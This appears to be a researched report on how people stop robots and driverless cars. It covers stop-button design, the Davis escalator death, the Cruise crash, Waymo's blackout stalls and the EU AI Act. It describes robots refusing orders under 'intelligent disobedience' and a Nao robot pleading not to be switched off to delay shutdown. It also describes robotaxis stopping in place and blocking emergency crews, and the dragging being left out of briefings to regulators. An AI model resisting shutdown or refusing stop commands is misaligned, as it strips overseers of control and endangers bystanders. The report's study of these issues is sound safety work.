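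The main weakness is abuse. Pressing the button takes a second, but the robot can't restart until an authorised person has come and checked it. If that takes six minutes and a child presses the button ten times a day, the robot loses an hour of work each day. That could be serious for someone who relies on it to bring meals or medicine. A prank could also injure someone if the robot is a humanoid that falls when it loses power.

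Transit authorities have dealt with misuse of emergency stops for decades. London's railway byelaws set a fine for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Perez adds that when anyone can press a button, it may be impossible to identify the person who did. A robot could save a few seconds of video before and after each press, though many households would object to more recording.

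Quicker restarts would be a safer response to repeated false alarms than making the robot ignore the button, which would be dangerous because a real emergency can follow a run of pranks. If the robot was empty-handed and upright when it stopped, an authorised person could check the room through its cameras and restart it remotely, provided the cameras covered every place where someone might be. A gentle stop would also make each prank less harmful.

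Restricting who can restart a robot can also trap someone. Suppose a robot stops with its arm across a patient's legs, and the only person with the restart code is at work. Anyone present should be able to free the patient by hand, for example by releasing a brake and lifting the arm, without switching the robot back on.

### Should a robot ever refuse an order?

Even an authorised person can give a dangerous order. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that robots should sometimes refuse, as guide dogs do. If a blind handler tells a trained dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which tested Boston Dynamics' Spot as a guide, describes this as the dog understanding something about its surroundings that the handler doesn't. Its comparison of the dog and the robot lists this ability as only "possible" for the robot.

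Mirsky uses a five-step model that she developed with the computer scientist Peter Stone. At a road crossing it would work like this:

1. The robot has a standing goal, which is to keep the handler safe.
2. It interprets the handler's immediate instruction, "forward".
3. It infers the handler's plan, which is to cross here and now.
4. It checks the plan against both goals and finds a conflict, because a car is coming.
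5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict. It could suggest waiting, ask what the handler wants or, if necessary, override the instruction.

By inferring the handler's plan, the robot can object early. If the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that the handler can't use safely, the robot can propose another route before they get there.

Obedience also has drawbacks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) uses a mathematical model to show that a blindly obedient robot can't do better than the person instructing it. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a robot that follows a human leader but knows more than the leader about hazards. In the model, the robot prevents harm even when there is no safe route to the goal. However, the model assumes that hazards don't change over time, which is a large simplification for a road with traffic.

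The objection to letting a robot refuse bad orders is that it could also refuse good ones, because its sensors are wrong or because it has learned to avoid interruptions. Mirsky also warns that someone could override the robot's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey, and she recommends a second layer of protection against this. She proposes starting with tasks where the robot and the person have the same goal, setting clear limits on what the robot may do by itself, and leaving ultimate control with its human designers.

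Giving designers ultimate control doesn't necessarily help the person standing next to the robot. In Mirsky's example of a surgical robot, the developers control the thresholds at which the robot acts on its own, so a surgeon in the operating theatre might be unable to overrule it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) instead assumes a chain of command through which the person who gave the order can override the robot's objection.

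An override is less safe if the robot raises many false alarms. Suppose a handler says "forward" 1,000 times, and five of those orders are unsafe. The robot refuses all five, but it also wrongly refuses 2% of the safe ones, or about 20, so four out of five refusals are mistakes. A handler who learns this will probably get used to overriding the robot, even when a car is coming. It would help if the robot gave a reason, such as "car from the left", that the handler could check by listening.

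Letting a robot refuse to stop creates most of the danger, but most of Mirsky's examples don't require that. The guide dog stays on the kerb, a robot vacuum refuses to continue when it detects a small animal, and a surgical robot pauses when it detects unexpected bleeding. A mistaken refusal of this kind usually just causes a delay, although a pause in surgery can do more harm. But Mirsky also imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through a fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and a driverless car that exceeds its speed limit to get a sick passenger to help. A mistake in either of these cases could put a fast or heavy machine among people who had no reason to expect it.

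Designers could therefore let a robot reject commands to move while requiring it to obey every command to stop. This matches the earlier rule that no layer of control can cancel a stop issued by a layer closer to the motors.

### What happened at Davis station

People may fail to stop a machine even when they are allowed to. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the transit authority took more than 22 minutes to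 reach him.

Two riders pulled at the man briefly before moving on, so they evidently saw that something was wrong. The first call for help came after about 20 minutes. Perez also cites research using security footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Indifference is therefore too simple an explanation for the riders' behavior. The two who pulled at the man may not have known about the button or connected it with what they were seeing, or they may have assumed that only staff could use it.

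After the death, the transit authority launched a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On 31 July, clothing caught on the same escalator again, and a woman fell and injured her hand. Perez reports that this time someone pressed the button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) says the person ahead of her pressed it. A transit spokesperson quoted in Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) repeated that "any member of the public" could stop an escalator.

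In June, passers-by had also stopped an escalator after it caught someone's loose clothing, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). Firefighters and transit officials freed the person, who was unhurt.

Reminders seem to help, but these cases are too few to prove it. Riders may have learned as much about the button from news coverage of the death as from the campaign. The woman in July also had another rider just ahead of her, while the man in February fell when the station was probably quiet.

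Stop controls also vary more between robots than between escalators, whose button is in roughly the same place at every station. A visitor who meets an unfamiliar humanoid might have to look for a button on its back or know a three-button combination like Oli's. If manufacturers agreed on where to put the button and what it looked like, people could learn once how to stop any robot.

### Trained people hesitate too

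Pilots know how to break off a landing and have clear rules about when to do it. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up near the runway, the approach is unstable, and the pilots are supposed to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. Perez, citing a 2017 report from the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

Part of the explanation may be that most unstable approaches still end in an ordinary landing, which gives the pilot no sign that continuing was the wrong decision. Similarly, someone supervising a robot that often passes too close to people could come to see near misses as normal after many of them cause no injury. Perez says aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore. A robot could likewise slow down and sound an alarm as soon as it broke a distance limit,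 without waiting for the supervisor to decide whether the case was serious.

Supervisors also lose concentration when they rarely have to act. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect, and that having a person nominally in charge makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. He studied decisions about matters such as benefits or bail, where the overseer usually has more time to think than someone watching a robot. The loss of concentration may be worse with robots, because so little happens for most of a shift.

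Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and that the public should be able to review that evidence. A company that relies on remote supervisors could gather similar evidence by staging hazards without warning and measuring how many the supervisors stop, and how quickly. It could also identify some poor arrangements by arithmetic alone. If one supervisor looks at 12 robots in turn for five seconds each, a hazard that begins just after the supervisor looks away can go unseen for 55 seconds.

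Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents gives a rough idea of how often anyone stops a harmful system. In about 80% of the incidents, no one stopped the system. When the harm was physical, including harm from vehicles and robots, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it. Two language models classified the incidents, so some classifications may be wrong. The data also come from a collection of cases in which AI caused harm, so they probably miss many cases in which someone stopped the system in time to prevent it.

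### When the robot asks to stay on

A robot's behaviour can also discourage people from switching it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) studied this with 85 people, nearly all students. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions. The robot chatted and joked with half of them and kept strictly to the task with the rest. An experimenter secretly controlled it from another room.

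Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then said to 43 of them, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. With so few people, the true rate after a plea could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

People who did switch the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds to try if it had pleaded, and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. The delay also depended on how the robot had talked earlier.

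| Earlier conversation | Average delay without a plea | Average delay with a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and personal | 5.1 s | 6.2 s |
| Strictly about the task | 4.3 s | 14.4 s |

Horstmann and colleagues expected the friendly robot to cause the longest delay. They suggest that the plea was more confusing coming from a robot that had shown no emotion before. The times behind the 14.4-second average also varied a lot, and a few very slow people may have raised it.

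Some participants who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others said they were curious, surprised or afraid of doing something wrong. The plea had less effect on people with strongly negative attitudes to robots. This is a concern for household safety, because people who buy a robot probably like robots more than most people do.

No direct replication seems to have been published, so the 30% figure comes from one small experiment. The hesitation has more support. In an earlier study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, the robot also begged to stay on, and people took 34.5 seconds to switch it off if it had seemed intelligent and agreeable, but 11.8 seconds if it had seemed neither, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Good News*. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people experience a robot's shutdown, reports that people commonly hesitate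 and show discomfort when asked to turn a robot off.

None of this shows that people would hesitate while a robot was hurting someone, since Nao was harmless and the participants had a free choice. Clear instructions can also overcome the reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which every participant, when urged by an experimenter, gave a robot what they believed was the strongest available electric shock. A household might benefit from practising how to stop its robot and agreeing beforehand to do so whatever the robot says.

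Designers can remove the problem more directly by never letting a robot plead to stay on. If the robot has something useful to report, such as that it is holding a patient, it should begin its safe stop first and report this while stopping. That way, nobody has to weigh a request before pressing the button.

Participants in the experiment also had trouble using the off button. They had to hold it down to switch Nao off, and 35 of the 71 who tried needed more than one attempt. Eleven people needed the experimenter's help, although they had already been shown how the button worked. Nao's button wasn't an emergency stop, but the result is a good reason to use a button that needs only one press.

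### Hazards that are too fast for a person

Pressing the button within one second of noticing a danger is realistic only for a person who is already watching with a hand near the button. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people took 4.7 seconds even when the robot was in front of them and said nothing, though they had no reason to hurry.

The humanoid in Shaoxing kicked a controller out of its operator's hand. Suppose a child had been standing there instead, 60 centimetres from the robot's foot, and the foot took 0.3 seconds to reach her. Both figures are assumptions. Someone who began to react as soon as the leg moved would press the button one second later, 0.7 seconds after the foot had hit her.

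An automatic stop has a chance. If the foot speeds up steadily, it accelerates at

2 × 0.6/0.3² ≈ 13.3 metres per second squared

and reaches her at 4 metres a second. If the leg can brake as hard as it accelerates, and the robot begins braking after t seconds, the foot travels 13.3t² metres in total. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it stops after 13 centimetres. The latest moment at which braking would still help is about 0.21 seconds after the kick begins. To press the button by then, a person with a one-second reaction time would have to see the kick coming 0.8 seconds before the leg moved.

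Braking a leg that hard could make the robot fall, so it is better not to start the kick. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second could come almost half a metre closer during the kick. If the foot can reach one metre, the robot would need about 1.5 metres of clear space in front of it before kicking, plus an allowance for sensor errors. A household robot has no obvious need to kick and could simply limit how fast its legs and arms move near people.

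People have more time to stop a robot that moves slowly. A humanoid walking at one metre a second towards a child two metres away would, on the earlier estimate, need about half a metre to stop. If a parent presses the button after one second, the robot stops half a metre short of the child. If the parent takes 1.5 seconds, it only just stops in time, and with any longer delay it hits the child.

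The times in the table below are rough and would depend on the robot.

| Hazard | Time available | Can a person's stop prevent the injury? | Automatic protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint slowly winds in someone's sleeve | Tens of seconds | Usually, if someone nearby knows how to stop the robot | A limit on the joint's force |
| A wheeled robot 3 m from the stairs moves towards them at 0.5 m/s | 6 seconds | Yes, if someone is watching | A sensor that detects the drop |
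| A humanoid walks towards a child 2 m away | 2 seconds | Only if someone is ready to press the button | A protective stop |
| A gripper closes on a finger | A fraction of a second | No, though someone can free the finger afterwards | A limit on grip force |
| A leg or arm swings at someone | A fraction of a second | No | A speed limit and a clear space |
| A humanoid falls after losing power | About a second | No, and cutting the power may have caused the fall | A safe distance or a low posture |

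People are most useful for catching hazards that develop slowly and that the robot may not recognise. A parent may notice that the robot is carrying the wrong medicine, frightening a grandparent or blocking the door while someone is trying to leave, none of which a distance sensor would detect. But where an injury can happen within about two seconds, the robot needs protection that doesn't depend on anyone pressing a button.

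People also need automatic protection from slow hazards when nobody is watching. At night, a robot could spend several minutes winding a blanket around a sleeping patient without anyone noticing. If the robot can't detect that this is happening, it should stay on its charger until someone is awake to supervise it.

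## What have driverless cars shown about stopping in public?

Unlike a household robot, a driverless taxi operates among pedestrians, cyclists and ambulance crews who never agreed to supervise it and may not know how to stop it. Few other robots have worked among the public on such a large scale. Waymo (2026), the leading American robotaxi company, reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides every week.

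Much of the evidence about how driverless cars stop in public comes from two failures in San Francisco. In 2023, a car that had just hit a woman stopped and then started moving again, when it should have stayed where it was. In 2025, cars across the city stood still in the road instead of clearing it.

### How a car chooses where to stop

A driverless car that can't continue its trip safely has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, an engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading, because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available and J3016 disclaims any role as a safety standard. For example, a car resting across a railway line could count as stable and stopped.

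Stopping in the lane is quick and requires little of the car, but it blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to steer, sense its surroundings and locate the edge of the road. Driving on to a depot requires nearly all the car's abilities. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left the car, according to an investigation report it filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

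| Level | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering clear of places such as junctions |
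| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This works for faults that the car can detect in itself. After a collision, the car also has to determine what has happened around it, and Cruise used a separate collision detection system for this. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the system made the car pull over or stay put depending on who or what was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed.

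### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman walked against the signal into the crossing on the far side of the junction. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and later fled.

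Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Exponent's timings with those in the main investigation report. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crossing while the Cruise car is speeding up |
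| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its cameras and microphones |
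| 5.8 s | It detects that its wheels are turning at inconsistent rates and begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had started braking when she landed, two seconds after the Nissan hit her. Koopman therefore seems right that the car had enough warning to stop.

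The second movement had two causes. The software's estimate of the woman's position was wrong at the moment of impact, so it classified a frontal collision as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision of this kind instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the instruction, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the spot where the car had stopped and searched for another.

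The car pulled over because its software was wrong about where the impact had happened, not because it failed to recognise the woman as a person. Cruise had programmed the collision system to treat anything other than a vehicle or a similarly large object as a possible pedestrian, but the location error made that precaution fail.

Pulling over is a standard safe manoeuvre, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The manoeuvre was dangerous here because the car misclassified its situation. Even a stopping routine tested thousands of times can hurt someone if the robot uses it in circumstances it wasn't designed for.

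A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. A wheel also spun as her body resisted the car's movement. The car stopped because its wheel sensors gave conflicting readings, which put it into one of the degraded states in Cruise's ranking. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. A simple check on the wheels limited the harm without using any information about pedestrians.

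Koopman recommends that a car locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves after a collision. He also thinks it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise had a reason to avoid waiting. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company had faced complaints about stranded vehicles almost from the start of its service in 2022. Koopman suggests that these complaints may have influenced the design.

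Cruise replaced the software in 950 driving systems and said the update would have kept the car still. It estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", which was true for a fleet that had driven about five million miles in total. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would cover 10 million to 100 million miles in two and a half weeks to six months.

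### What remote staff saw and what officials heard

Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona. According to notes from interviews the following week, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. They had connected quickly, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, which was too short for any remote supervisor to assess the scene. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

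The staff's information then did not reach the people who needed it. Based on the remote centre's description, Cruise first classed the crash as minor, and it took two hours to upgrade it. A bystander called the emergency services after two minutes, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

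More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day. The company's representatives didn't mention it because they planned to play the full video and rely on that to show what happened. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Journalists received a shorter version that left out the dragging.

On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, saying the company had failed to disclose the second movement. Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. In December the state's utilities regulator ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

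The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote the main investigation report, found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also didn't interview the regulators. The technical findings are easier to trust because they come from recorded data and many of them reflect badly on the company that paid for them.

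### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

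SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That is half the fleet the company reported two months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

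Waymo blames the backlog of requests for the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, which could have left some cars unable to reach anyone. These problems need different remedies, because extra staff can't help a car with no connection.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution for one car at a confusing junction, but when hundreds do it at once, they block the roads for everyone, including each other. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis boxed in by other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately. The minimal risk condition doesn't cover cars blocking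 each other either, because it describes the state of a single vehicle.

Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and directed cars to pull over so that it could return them to depots in stages. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

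Having the cars request human confirmation less often is a better remedy than hiring enough people for the worst day of the year, but it removes a human check when traffic is most unusual. Waymo presents the 7,000 crossings as a success. Even if none ended in a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, by the same calculation that applies to tests of stop systems. The crossings are also weaker evidence for unaided driving because a remote worker confirmed some of them.

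### How many helpers a fleet needs

The number of remote workers busy at any time is

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

If each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour, they keep about 17 people busy. If each car needs a minute of help every five minutes instead, the fleet needs 200 people. A change in conditions across the city can cause this increase even if nothing breaks, because it affects all the cars at once.

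Suppose the company still has only 17 people on duty. They can answer 17 requests a minute, so helping all 1,000 cars once takes about 59 minutes. In that time, each car drives for four minutes, waits for 54 and gets help for one. At any moment, about 915 cars are stopped, waiting for help, and fewer than 70 are driving by themselves.

Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at a time, or one for every 43 vehicles. If the whole fleet were on the road, each car could get about 1.4 minutes of help an hour. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, because Waymo says most exchanges last only seconds. If each took ten seconds, every car could request help about eight times an hour. But a car that requested help at every dark junction could use up its share within a few streets, and a worker studying a blocked junction would probably need longer than ten seconds.

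Outsiders can't check whether this is enough. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies and none disclosed how often remote staff step in. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to vehicles in operation, although it had published its overall numbers two weeks earlier. It also didn't say when it would have enough capacity to respond more quickly.

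### Advice or remote driving?

In remote assistance, a distant person gives a vehicle advice or permission, but the vehicle controls its movements. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes. Waymo says it uses only remote assistance on American roads. According to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, Waymo's workers respond when a car sends a request for help rather than passively watching live video, and the car can reject their suggestions.

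The distinction matters partly because of delay. Waymo told Markey that the median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive, react, and wait for the command to travel back. If reacting takes one second, the whole process takes 1.3 seconds from an American centre and 1.5 from one abroad, during which a car moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 14 to 17 metres. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car has requested guidance.

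These figures are also medians, so half of all messages take longer, and a power cut that overloads the mobile network could make the delays much worse. Axios reports that delays differed between companies, and that each company seems to decide for itself how much delay is acceptable.

Waymo's rule has one exception. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at about 3 kilometres an hour, though the company says this has happened only in training. At that speed, a car moves about 1.3 metres during a 1.5-second delay, which seems manageable if the car can still stop itself for a pedestrian.

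In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) rejects the industry's distinction and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He thinks what matters is whether the car and the remote worker are acceptably safe together. This view is reasonable when a car has stopped because of uncertainty, since a worker who wrongly answers that the way is clear may override the uncertainty that triggered the request for help. TechYes's list of safety incidents related to remote workers includes one in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus.

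The car can reject advice, which protects against some of these mistakes, but only when its own sensors detect the problem. But like other robots, it shouldn't be able to reject an instruction to stay where it is from a firefighter who can see someone underneath it.

Remote help also comes too late for many sudden hazards. The Particle.news article *Waymo Says Some Robotaxis Get Remote Help From the Philippines* reports that two federal agencies opened investigations after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica.

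### What police and firefighters can do

Emergency crews at the Cruise crash spoke to the remote staff through the car and asked them to keep it still while they freed the woman. This worked because the staff answered, but during the power cut Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city staff in one case. Waymo had by then trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its vehicles, but such training is of little use if workers need to phone the company and nobody answers.

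California has since adopted new rules, partly to carry out a state law, AB 1777. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes most of the powers in the table below. The last column is an assessment based on the two San Francisco cases.

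| What responders need | What the rules provide | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To keep a car still or get information about it | A two-way link, with an answer from the company within 30 seconds | Too many people call at once |
| To move a stalled car | Access to a manual override | The responder has never used that model |
| To keep cars out of an area | An electronic order, called a geofence, which local emergency officials can issue | A car has no signal, or other cars have boxed it in |

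When a company receives a geofence order, it has two minutes to direct its cars out of the area. A car stuck in a traffic jam may take much longer to leave. Cars still need the manual override, because a car that has lost its connection won't receive the order. Every year, companies must update their plans for working with emergency crews.

The police can now cite a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though a public record of violations might motivate it. The DMV has a stronger power, because it can limit a company's fleet size, operating area and speed, and the weather in which its cars may drive, according to CDLLife. It could use this power to tie fleet size to the help available in an emergency. In the earlier example, 17 remote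 workers could support 1,000 cars on a normal day but only 85 if each car needed a minute of help every five minutes.

### What carries over to pavements and homes

Any robot that has touched someone should locate that person before it moves again. A parked car can stay still and wait for an ambulance, but a robot arm pressing someone against a kitchen counter should release the pressure at once, and a legged robot may need another step to avoid falling on them. The designer has to decide which of these responses follows contact, and what the robot should do when its sensors give conflicting locations for the contact.

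Companies that sell household robots could also run out of remote helpers. If 100,000 robots each need one minute of help a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, about 70 helpers on duty at a time can handle the work. If a faulty software update makes all the robots ask for help within the same hour, the company needs nearly 1,700. A power cut may also switch off the home's internet router and leave the robot unable to reach a helper.

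Remote driving is more practical for a delivery robot on a pavement than for a car. At 5 kilometres an hour, the robot travels about two metres during a 1.5-second delay. That is still too far if a toddler is right in front of it, so it needs its own protective stop. A stalled robot is also easier to deal with if it is light enough for a passer-by to push aside. It may still block a wheelchair user who can't push it or go round it, so stopping in the middle of the pavement is not always harmless.

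Most of California's emergency powers rely on a company that runs the fleet, holds a permit and can answer the phone. A city could require delivery robots to have a company like this behind them. A privately owned humanoid may have no operator on call, in which case a firefighter would have only the robot's own stop button.

Much of what the public knows about the Cruise crash comes from the car's recordings and from later investigations. Federal rules also require the companies that make and run automated vehicles to report certain crashes. At home, there may be no bystander to call for help, and if the robot keeps no record, the manufacturer might never learn that someone was hurt.

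## What does the law require?

Some robots sold in Europe will soon have to keep safety records, but a robot in a private home might not have to, depending on which rules apply to it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) covers how manufacturers design and build machines. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems and puts the strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk. An amending law changed how the two apply together in July 2026, and most of the provisions that matter for robots don't apply yet.

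### The stop button in Article 14

*Article 14* of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system has to "come to a halt in a safe state".

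For robots, the most useful part of the requirement is that the system must stop in a safe state. A humanoid that drops a pot of hot water and falls over when someone presses its stop button is hardly in a safe state. But the Act doesn't define "safe state", and providers have to give people oversight abilities, including the ability to stop the system, only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 requires a stop button only for the people assigned to oversee the system. In a care home, that might be a trained carer. The manufacturer may also provide a button for visitors, but the article does not require one, even though a visitor's sleeve could get caught in the robot's arm.

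A second duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. For example, if a care home found that its lifting robot had bruised two residents in a week, it would have to take the robot out of service, even if nobody had needed to press a button during either lift. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence is needed and when use may resume. A family using a robot at home has no such duty, because the Act excludes personal use from its definition of deployer.

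### Which robots count as high-risk?

Article 6(1) sets two conditions for AI in products. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an independent body, which checks that it meets the legal requirements.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first condition. A component now meets it if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the law's introductory notes, AI meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance has no safety function. A neural network that detects people and triggers a protective stop clearly has one. The policy that carries the pot is harder to classify. Its maker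 could describe it as household help, but its failure could scald someone, and the second half of the definition seems to cover that.

The second condition probably excludes many robot policies anyway. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment for some machines, including those in which machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A robot that leaves its safety functions to a conventional controller could avoid this category, so manufacturers have a reason to keep learned software out of the stop circuit. That is sensible while nobody can show how often such software fails. But it could also discourage a company from adding a learned person detector as an extra safeguard, since the robot might then need an independent assessment.

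Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's full high-risk rules will not apply directly to most robots. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and those rules apply directly only to products covered by the first. The European Union moved machinery to the second list, so Article 14 will not apply directly to a robot that is high-risk only because it is a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that in principle manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

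| Robot | Main EU rules on oversight and stopping | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse humanoid with a learned person detector in its stop system | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to follow | January 2027, and by 2 August 2028 for the AI requirements |
| Surgical robot that is high-risk as a medical device | Medical device law and Article 14 directly | 2 August 2028 for Article 14 |
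| Care robot with a system that infers patients' emotions | Article 14 directly, for that system | 2 December 2027 |
| Home robot that counts as a household appliance | Mainly rules for radio or electrical equipment | Already in force |

The third row has an earlier date because the AI Act lists emotion recognition separately as a high-risk use. Article 14 would then cover the software that analyzes the patient's face, but not necessarily the robot arm that lifts the patient.

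The deployer's duty to suspend use, in Article 26 of the AI Act, seems to be lost for machinery. The Omnibus lists the parts of the Act that the Commission must carry over, and Article 26 isn't among them. The list does include the whole section containing Article 14, along with articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission could argue that an equal level of protection requires a similar duty, but it has to put the new rules in an annex on design and construction, which is an odd place for a duty on deployers such as care homes. Member states may set their own rules to protect people who use machinery, so a country could impose the duty itself.

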